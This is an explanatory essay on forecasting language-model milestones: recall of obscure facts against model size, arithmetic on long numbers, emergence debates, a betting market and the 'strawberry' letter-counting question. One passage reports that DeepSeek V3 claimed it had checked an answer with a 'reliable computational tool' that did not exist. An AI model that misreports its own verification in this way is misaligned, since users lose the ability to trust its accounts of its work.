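If there are a billion facts in all, a model that stores the million most common scores about 67%, one that stores 10 million scores 78%, and one that stores 100 million scores 89%. Each tenfold increase adds 11 points because the extra facts, though far more numerous, each come up far less often.

The choice of questions matters as much as the power law. If the test drew evenly from all billion facts, the same three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%, in direct proportion to their size. Li attributes the logarithm to the power law alone, arguing that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically. But in a power law that number grows as a power of the cutoff, so his argument also requires the questions to be spread over many levels of rarity, as they are in his own test.

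### Size and topic frequency in one formula

Forecasters often need a prediction for a particular subject, not an average across subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) give a formula that includes both quantities in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. Software called SourceVerify checked the resulting 8,913 references against library catalogues. Each reference's score combines the accuracy of its details with its relevance to the topic.

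Their main fit uses 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log10(P) + 0.46 log10(S) − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarship, used as a proxy for the unknown amount of training text. The result is a sigmoid, with small models on rare topics near the bottom, where they mostly invent references, and large models on common topics near the top.

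Setting z to zero gives the model size at which quality reaches one half. That size is 41 billion parameters for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 1.1 trillion for rural school dropout, which has 32. A tenfold increase in parameters offsets a roughly 1,650-fold drop in the number of works, so in this formula quality is much more sensitive to model size than to the number of works.

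Smith and colleagues attribute the shape to interference between concepts. A model stores more concepts than it has independent directions, so the concepts overlap. More mentions of a concept strengthen its signal, and more parameters reduce the noise from other concepts. They concede that the data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A separate result supports the idea that larger models recall rarer material. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

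The formula accounts for 60% of the variance across models and topics. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Within single families, the reported figures rise to between 74% and 94%, but those are straight-line fits to as few as three models. Models of the same size but with different training can differ in quality by up to 0.23, a large difference that the formula leaves out. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four checked its verdicts against human ratings and found 94.4% agreement, and SourceVerify passed no invented reference as real.

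DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The printed coefficients give 33 trillion, and changing the size coefficient alone by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 18 to 66 trillion. All these estimates are thousands of times smaller than Kandpal and colleagues' 10^18. The tasks differ, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but a forecaster can't assume that the size required for one recall test applies to another.

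### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li built *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate how many parameters a model has, even when its developer keeps the number secret. If recall depends on size, it should be possible to work out the rough number from the model's score. The test has 1,400 questions. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata and ask for facts such as founding years, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones, and the remaining 97 were added to fill gaps.

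The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on how six reference models of increasing size answer them. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six got wrong. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions after an audit and fitted a line to 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

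| Tier | Reference model that answers it | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 |

Each tier follows its own sigmoid, steepest at a different model size, and the average of these curves is close to a straight line. Overall, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, with an R² of 0.910. Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as one would expect if facts are stored throughout the model.

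Li then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 92. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few of the 93 models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates in that range are extrapolations.

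The most important result for forecasting dates is that models of a fixed size have improved slowly, if at all, at recalling obscure facts. On many other benchmarks, small models keep catching up with older, larger ones. The Densing Law is an empirical claim from 2024 that the capability developers get from a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. If it applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The corresponding gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was about 2 points a month.

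Li's explanation is that better training can fit more skill into the same parameters, but a model can't work out the year a museum opened unless it has the date stored. SimpleQA scores are consistent with this, with a gain of 0.03 points a month at fixed size, although he had only ten models to compare. The lack of a significant gain doesn't prove there was no gain. The top of his interval is four points a year, as much as a model would gain by growing 1.8-fold. That is still far below the Densing Law's rate, which would be equivalent to growing more than tenfold.

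### Refusals and the choice of questions

The paper is a preprint with Li as sole author. A coding agent did much of the work and writing under his direction. He posted the first version after about four days, without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems.

The first version deducted points for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer. Some asked about a researcher who shares a name with another. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that other defensible settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that he had known the paper was premature. His revised version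 drops the deduction and reports ranges. The trend over time stayed flat in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, so it deserves considerably more trust than the estimates for individual models.

Dropping the deduction created a different distortion, because a refusal now earns the same zero as a wrong guess. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. If the drop in score reflected a change in size, the newer model would be more than 20 times smaller. It is much more likely that the newer model declines to answer more readily when uncertain, though the refusals don't show how many of the answers it had stored.

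Letting a model reason before it answers also changes the result. Among 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) isolates this effect on SimpleQA Verified by using models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The parameters are the same in both settings, so any difference comes from elicitation rather than from what the model has stored.

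Li's choice of questions probably makes the trend look stronger than it is. He dropped about 15% of them because a larger reference model failed where a smaller one succeeded. Some of those questions were surely ambiguous, but dropping them all removes evidence that larger models sometimes fail to recall facts that smaller ones recall. In his checks, he left a reference model out of the fit, but that doesn't restore the discarded questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro defines the sixth tier, so it naturally does very well on it, as do its close relatives.

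Question selection can also lower scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, filtered to keep only questions that remained challenging for models. Today's models start with low scores on such a test partly because their mistakes determined which questions were included. A new model that could recall no more facts overall, but different ones, would score higher. A forecaster who measures progress from the first published score would mistake some of that increase for an improvement in recall.

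### One contest, put to successive models

Li's project grew out of a question he and a few colleagues had been asking new models for three years about what they knew of Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at his old university, the University of Science and Technology of China. The contest's challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles, and the organizers publish write-ups, so anybody can check whether a title is real. For the paper, Li asked 12 models to name each year's challenges.

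| Model | Release | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | the same five invented titles for nine different years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | real titles for several years, about 19 of them from 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about six real titles a year for 2021 to 2023, and one probable invention |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none, because the output ended during its reasoning |
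| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | correct founding year, invented titles |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | real titles from 2023 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | mostly real titles for 2018 to 2024, wrong founding year |

The titles are hard to guess, so a list of real ones is strong evidence that the model was trained on the write-ups, or text derived from them, and retained some of it. The question also tests whether a model knows what was in the contest, beyond knowing that it exists, which GPT-4o did.

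The timing of the change is less certain than Li suggests. He concludes that models began absorbing the write-ups because of some change in training during the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models come from different companies, and he reports no model released between them, so either company's training data could have changed earlier or later. GPT-5's blank answer gives no information about its memory. In the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 declines to list titles in one place and lists mostly real ones in another, so results vary between attempts even for the same model.

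The question is also a poor measure of model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the largest open-weight model in Li's study, and it invented its titles more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had named real ones. A single question can't average out such accidents, so Li moved to 1,400 questions.

In his larger data set, models gave the right name for well-known institutions and places 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Most text about a famous bridge repeats its name and leaves out the year it opened. Models knew the founding years of journals more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns less often. For computer scientists, citation counts and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized them. Having built a widely used tool helped a great deal, probably because tutorials and documentation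 repeat the maker's name. To judge when a model will know a fact, a forecaster should therefore estimate how many pages state that exact fact. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that, for rare questions, the number of pages mentioning only the subject or only the answer did not predict accuracy.

### Putting a date on a recall milestone

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when a model will first score 90% on Li's test without search. GPT-5.5 Pro's 83.4% leaves 6.6 points to gain. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, gaining them takes a model 2.6 times larger. The forecaster needs to know only how fast the largest models are growing, not GPT-5.5 Pro's size. If they double in size every year, the line reaches 90% in a little under a year and a half.

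That date is probably too early because of the seventh tier. An average of 90% over seven tiers requires a total of 6.3 out of 7. The best models answer at most about 28% of the seventh tier, so even perfect scores on the other six would give 6.28, or 89.7%. If the first five tiers were perfect and the sixth reached 90%, the seventh would still have to reach 40%. Among open-weight models, accuracy on the seventh tier has risen by only 2.2 points per tenfold increase in size. It may rise faster as models grow, as accuracy on the middle tiers did at smaller sizes. The straight-line forecast assumes this will happen, but nobody has observed it.

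Growth in size is uncertain because the leading developers don't publish parameter counts. Recall also depends on what they choose to train on. A commenter under Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubts that training on the rarest text is worthwhile. If that's right, recall would grow more slowly than size. But a developer who wanted to pass the test could show the model rare facts more often, as Lu and colleagues suggest. If the questions are public, a developer could also train on the 1,400 answers, which even a very small model could memorize. A sound forecasting question would therefore use new items from the same sources. It would also specify how to treat refusals.

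Whether the test allows search matters more than all of this. *SimpleQA Verified* reports near-perfect scores when models can use tools, so by September 2025 models had in effect already reached a 90% milestone on that test with search allowed. Without search, the date depends on how large developers make their next models and what text they train them on.

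## Adding and multiplying long numbers

A model can memorize a fact such as the year a bridge opened, but there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, so a model that can multiply any pair has to work out the answer. A forecast that extrapolated the results from 2020 to 2023 would have predicted slow progress. By June 2026, three models had made no mistakes on a short test that included problems as large as nine digits by nine digits.

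### The record from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems for each type of arithmetic task. The prompt included solved examples, and only exact answers counted as correct. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. It scored 25–26% on four-digit addition and subtraction, 9–10% on five-digit addition and subtraction, and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication.

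Memorization can't explain much of GPT-3's performance on addition. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its test and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

The scores fell much faster than they would have with a constant error rate per digit. Under the run-length formula used for pi, a score of 80.2% on three digits would drop to about 75% on four and 69% on five. Each digit evidently became harder to get right as the numbers got longer, so a forecaster couldn't work out the score at one length from the score at another.

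Models did worse at multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models between January and May 2023. On three-digit by three-digit problems, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%. With at most 500 problems per model, that gap could easily be due to chance. On larger problems, both models scored nearly zero.

### Tokens, carries and written steps

Part of the difficulty comes from how models split numbers into tokens. Older models had fixed vocabularies that split large numbers unpredictably, as *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes. Meta's Llama 3 instead uses fixed three-digit tokens, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), while Google's Gemma 2 gives each digit its own token. Even a regular scheme can misalign digits. Grouping digits in threes from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, but turns 234567 into 234 and 567. The last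 token then represents only the units in the first number, but the hundreds, tens and units in the second.

Better tokens help with addition more than with multiplication. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of GPT-2 trained on numbers split into single digits. It did well on four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 mostly failed, but multiplication remained harder to learn than addition and subtraction. Dziri and colleagues trained a large GPT-2 from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. It still failed on test problems that multiplied two three-digit numbers. Simple sums don't require single-digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% on simple addition for two sizes of Llama 3, against 98.5% for Gemma 2.

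Carrying is a deeper problem, because it makes the digits of an answer depend on one another. For example, 2,718 + 7,281 is 9,999, but 2,718 + 7,282 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the columns that determine the carry.

When the digits are random, a model can usually tell whether a column receives a carry by checking only the column to its right. If the two digits there add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. The model needs to look further right only if the total is exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that looks just one column ahead will therefore get most digits right but still fail on many long sums.

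A model that writes the answer backwards doesn't need to look ahead, because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry that it has already dealt with. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compared ways of writing the answer by training GPT-3 on 1,000 additions. The largest version's score rose from 2% to between 34% and 99.5%, depending on the format of the examples. Reversed digits and brief written working improved addition but made subtraction worse, so a format that helps with one operation may not help with another.

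In multiplication, nearly every digit of the answer depends on several digits of both numbers. The school method for 437 × 286 goes as follows:

1. Multiply 437 by 6. First, 6 × 7 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. Then 6 × 3 + 4 = 22, so write 2 and carry 2. Finally, 6 × 4 + 2 = 26. The result is 2,622.
2. Multiply 437 by 80 in the same way to get 34,960.
3. Multiply 437 by 200 to get 87,400.
4. Add the first two results to get 37,582.
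5. Add the third to get 124,982.

The final 2 depends only on 7 × 6. The 9 in the hundreds place depends on three one-digit products and any carry from the columns to its right. Dziri and colleagues found that models often got the easy digits at the ends right even when the answer was wrong, and a model can learn to guess those digits without learning to multiply.

If a model writes out the five steps, it can read each intermediate result before the next step. It then makes many easy predictions instead of one hard one, but it could get any of them wrong. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 one-digit multiplications, so a 1% error rate on each would spoil more than half of all attempts, even before counting mistakes in the additions.

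Dziri and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3 these steps. They trained it on about 1.8 million multiplications with answers only, and it became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written steps. They also kept training on the answers for 60 passes, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would eventually learn a general method, but it didn't. Showing GPT-4 a few examples with written steps raised its scores at most sizes, but they still fell towards zero as the problems grew.

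They backed this up with a mathematical argument. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε and that a calculation that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c per step. As the calculation gets longer, the chance of a wrong answer approaches at least

1 − c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 99%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, which is reasonable for a model that doesn't check its work, since a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. But if a model does check its work, c could be much larger. With c at 9% and ε still at 1%, the minimum failure rate is only 10%. The argument is sound if the error rate is fixed and recoveries are rare, but a forecaster had no good reason to expect either condition to last.

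### Whether arithmetic appears suddenly

Researchers also disagreed about how arithmetic improves as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Arithmetic was one of its main examples. On a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute (13 billion parameters), then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

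If that account is right, milestones in arithmetic are nearly impossible to forecast from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jump comes from the scoring. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it can turn steady gains per digit into a sudden rise. For a five-digit answer, if each digit is right or wrong independently of the others:

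| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 32.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77.4% |

The first 20-point gain in per-digit accuracy raises the exact-match score by 25 points, while the next gain of only 15 points raises it by another 45 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues supposed that a model's average loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters N:

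loss = (N / k)^α, with α negative

chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

chance that L tokens are right ≈ e^(−L × loss)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the answers of four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, counting how many tokens had to change to make each answer correct. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. A short test had hidden this, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on 100 questions.

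Published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formula. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Fitted to only the first two scores, a straight line against the logarithm of size predicts 32% for the largest model, and an ordinary sigmoid predicts 99%. The formula above predicts 72%, reasonably close to the reported 80%.

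This is encouraging, but a forecast based on two points is fragile. If the smallest model had scored 2%, the same formula would have predicted 56%. The formula was also published in 2023, when GPT-3's results were already well known.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens aren't independent. Berti and colleagues doubt that counting changed tokens measures arithmetic at all. If the right answer is 9,724 and the model writes 2,724, only one digit has to change, but the answer is off by 7,000. Their objection is fair if partial credit is meant to measure skill, but a poor measure of arithmetic can still help predict the exact-match score.

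Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match could disguise gradual gains, and had found that the loss on several tasks was improving while accuracy was still near chance. But they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply, or to explain why the individual steps of a calculation improve when they do. These questions matter more to a forecaster than whether the curve should be called "emergent".

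Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. These exams tested knowledge, so the result may not apply to arithmetic.

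The most useful newer evidence on addition comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small networks at each size. Networks of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The researchers trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

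At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained visible when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Some minimum size was still necessary, since single-layer networks never managed 40 digits, however wide they were.

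A curve drawn through one network per size can look smooth or abrupt by chance. Developers rarely train their largest model more than once, so the date of a milestone may also be partly luck. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale because of the cost. As a partial substitute, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two existing language models 80 times each and retrained them on exam questions. The smaller model's results fell into two groups on a training mix where the larger model succeeded consistently.

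Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models. Performance didn't jump sharply with model size on any of the 12 benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because averaging over many separately trained models would smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes.

### Reasoning models and the nine-digit product

These curves all plot accuracy against size or training, but the next large gain in multiplication came with *reasoning models*, which their developers train to write out long working before answering. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that now covers 67 models, shows the difference on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

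In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of the seven problems. Sixteen other models, including the latest from Google, Anthropic and Meta, solved four. No model solved the last problem, the nine-digit product.

The written working shows that the gain comes from splitting a hard multiplication into simpler ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766, which leaves one easy multiplication and one smaller one. But writing more didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than the same company's V3, and V3 wrote that it had checked an answer with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist.

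In Wei and colleagues' list, the ability to add four- and five-digit numbers appeared only at GPT-3's full size. But in another experiment on the list, training models to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, with about 3,500 times less training compute. The comparison is loose, because those small models were trained specifically on addition and GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt. Still, it should have made a forecaster doubt any date based on size alone.

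By 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had scored 35 out of 35, with five attempts at each product. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored only 10, so a recent release date did not guarantee a high score.

The comparison with 2025 is flawed because the earlier run used a rounded answer for the nine-digit product. The exact product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, which JavaScript rounded because its ordinary numbers can't represent every whole number of that size. A model that gave the exact answer in 2025 could therefore have been marked wrong. The June update corrected the expected answer, but the older models were not rerun, so it isn't certain that none of them could multiply the numbers correctly.

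The perfect scores also come from very few problems. If a model gets the same product right in all five of five independent attempts, its true success rate on that product could still be as low as 55%, using a 95% confidence limit. Both nine-digit numbers are simple runs of consecutive digits, so their product probably appears on many web pages. *Language Model Behavior* notes that even GPT-3 could add numbers that are common in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but did poorly on most large numbers. A fair test of the milestone would use hundreds of pairs of random nine-digit numbers.

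### Everyday calculations

Calculating reliably involves more than multiplying long numbers. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 everyday problems in subjects such as finance, health and physics. The chatbots (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) scored between 45% and 63%.

In one question, the models had to calculate the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The right answer is $53,892.27. Gemini and Grok gave that answer, while ChatGPT answered $53,908.65 and DeepSeek answered $53,890.45. An answer was correct only if it matched the reference after rounding, so DeepSeek got no credit for an error of less than two dollars.

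Rounding and precision accounted for 35% of the errors, and plain calculation mistakes for 33%. If these shares were similar for all five chatbots, calculation mistakes alone made roughly 12% to 18% of the answers wrong. The other errors included wrong formulas and wrong assumptions, which a model could make even if it multiplied perfectly.

Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the reference answers, and they left out the most trivial problems. They also tested free or widely used versions of the models, not necessarily the strongest ones. The scores therefore can't be compared with those from *LLM Mental Math* as if both measured the same skill. They do show why "can do arithmetic" is too vague for a milestone, because a forecaster needs to know whether the question is about multiplying two given numbers or choosing what to multiply.

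### The market on large-number arithmetic

Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic be able to…* was a betting question on whether, by 2026, such a model would work correctly with numbers much longer than those it was trained on. It was meant to distinguish learning a method from practising on long numbers. The rules allowed small-number arithmetic in the training data and required only addition. "Small" and "large" were relative, so a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits would count if it could handle 100 digits.

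The question resolved Yes on 6 January 2026. Its creator had tried Claude Opus on 100-digit numbers and reported that it "had no issues". The creator acknowledged that Anthropic might have trained the model extensively on such numbers, but thought this unlikely because it would waste a lot of money.

Traders had disagreed about what would count. While some argued over GPT-5.2, there were standing offers to buy Yes at 40% and No at 50%. One trader said people were "just betting on what interpretation the creator will accept".

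One argument was about *position encodings*, which indicate where each token is in the text. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, need this information. Ordinary encodings mark places in the text as a whole, so they don't directly show that the tens digit of one number belongs with the tens digit of another. "Abacus" encodings index digits by their place within each number, which makes the columns easier to line up. Zhao and colleagues used a related aid, adding text markers that identify matching digits. With these markers and reversed answers, earlier networks had managed sums 10 to 15 digits longer than any in their training.

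One trader thought that abacus encodings did part of the generalizing for the model and so broke the spirit of the question. Another replied that the network still had to learn addition, and that another encoding, FIRE, had also helped with longer numbers without marking digits. The creator accepted custom encodings but rejected the abacus paper because its networks had been trained only on narrow tasks, and the question required a language model.

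The wording supports the creator on both points. "Any language model" allows any network design, but a program that can only add isn't a language model in the usual sense. The phrase also covers reasoning models. The question didn't require an immediate answer, so a trader who expected written working to be excluded was adding a rule.

The objection about training data is much stronger. The question required a model trained *without* large-number arithmetic, and one trader insisted that GPT-5.2 had trained on it extensively. Another answered, correctly, that the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of all possible sums. But a model that has practised on some 100-digit sums fails the condition even if it has never seen the one it is tested on.

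The creator's argument from cost is also weak. A program can generate 100-digit sums at almost no cost. With three-digit tokens, a million of these sums would take up roughly 100 million tokens, or 0.01% of a trillion-token training set. Anthropic may not have included such sums in its training data, but cost wouldn't have prevented it from doing so.

The question didn't specify who had to prove what was in the training data, how many problems a model had to solve or how accurate it had to be. This let the creator settle the hardest condition by judging what was likely. On the wording alone, "not established" would have described the evidence better, since a test on Claude Opus shows that it can handle long numbers but not how it learned to. One trader, who bet on No, pointed out that somebody could test the claim properly with nanochat or a similar small model, whose training data the tester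 would control, but added that nobody would do it.

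## Counting letters and other one-question tests

Some of the best-known tests of language models have just one question. In 2024 the most popular was "How many r's are in strawberry?" The answer is three, but chatbots kept answering two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reprints an exchange from that August in which a user spells out the word for ChatGPT and counts three r's, and ChatGPT still replies that there are two.

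### Why tokens hide letters

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's vocabulary splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model represents each token as an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, which need not record that "berry" contains two r's. The model has to learn spelling indirectly from text, and it has to do so many times for the same word, because a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change the split. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens in a short table of variants of "strawberry".

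Models learn a good deal of spelling this way. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read properties of a word from the internal numbers of 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the probes recovered the word's first, last and most frequent letter better than cues such as word length would allow. About 70% of that information was already in the embeddings.

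Counting is harder because the model has to combine letters from several tokens. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) gave models of 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 counting questions and took the first token each model produced as its answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time. Yet probes could recover the right count from the early and middle layers, so Datta and colleagues concluded that the models often compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers.

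That may overstate the models' ability. Long words tend to contain more repeated letters, so a probe can do well by detecting length. Acharya and colleagues found a counting signal beyond such shortcuts only when they chose words for which the shortcuts were useless. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, so part of their evidence could have the same flaw.

A model that writes a word out letter by letter can avoid much of the difficulty, since each letter then gets its own token. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on a related task, counting all the characters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that fit in one token to 46.2% on words split into six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, which must explain some of the drop. But the paper also compared words with random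 strings of the same lengths, which split into smaller tokens. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons, which covered six tasks, showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

Tokenization can't explain every mistake. GPT-5 repeatedly counted three b's in "blueberry", even when a user changed the formatting so that single letters had their own tokens.

### When models got it right

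There is no single date when language models began to count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered the plain question correctly, but Gemini got it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra r and a stray parenthesis. A month later, Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT still answered "two" after the release of GPT-5.2. Both reports can be true, because answers vary between attempts and a chat service may use different models or settings for different users.

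On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry", according to TechRadar (2026). Users promptly tried "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google reports that ChatGPT repeatedly answered one. Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI search summaries were still wrongly stating in June that "Google" contains p's. A forecaster who predicted either November 2025 or April 2026 for "strawberry" could claim to be right, depending on how many correct answers in a row the question required. If the question had covered any common word, both dates would have been too early.

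The famous strawberry question may also have exaggerated the weakness, because people share the questions that models fail, not a random sample. According to Yank-Jacobs, most models of 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. That is poor for such an easy task, but someone who knew only the strawberry story might have expected worse.

Nobody seems to have published a large letter-counting test of the strongest models of late 2026. Among smaller open models, accuracy rises with size. In Larni and colleagues' character-counting task, versions of Qwen 3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% when the prompt included four worked examples.

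### How a famous question loses its value

Once thousands of web pages state that "strawberry" has three r's, a model can learn that fact the way it learns where Dante was born. It can then give the right answer without counting. This is an example of *contamination*, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data.

A developer can also target the question, by training on examples of it or by having the chatbot return a fixed reply. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. According to 9to5Google, people also suspected that ChatGPT's answer was hardcoded. The cranberry failure is consistent with a hardcoded answer, but also with a model that counts unreliably and happens to get "strawberry" right. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the training data.

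Training a model for a test can give it a real but perhaps narrow skill. Suppose a developer trains a model to count the r's in thousands of words. The model might then count r's well in any word and still miscount m's. Testers who varied only the word would wrongly conclude that the model could count letters in general, so they would need to vary the letter too.

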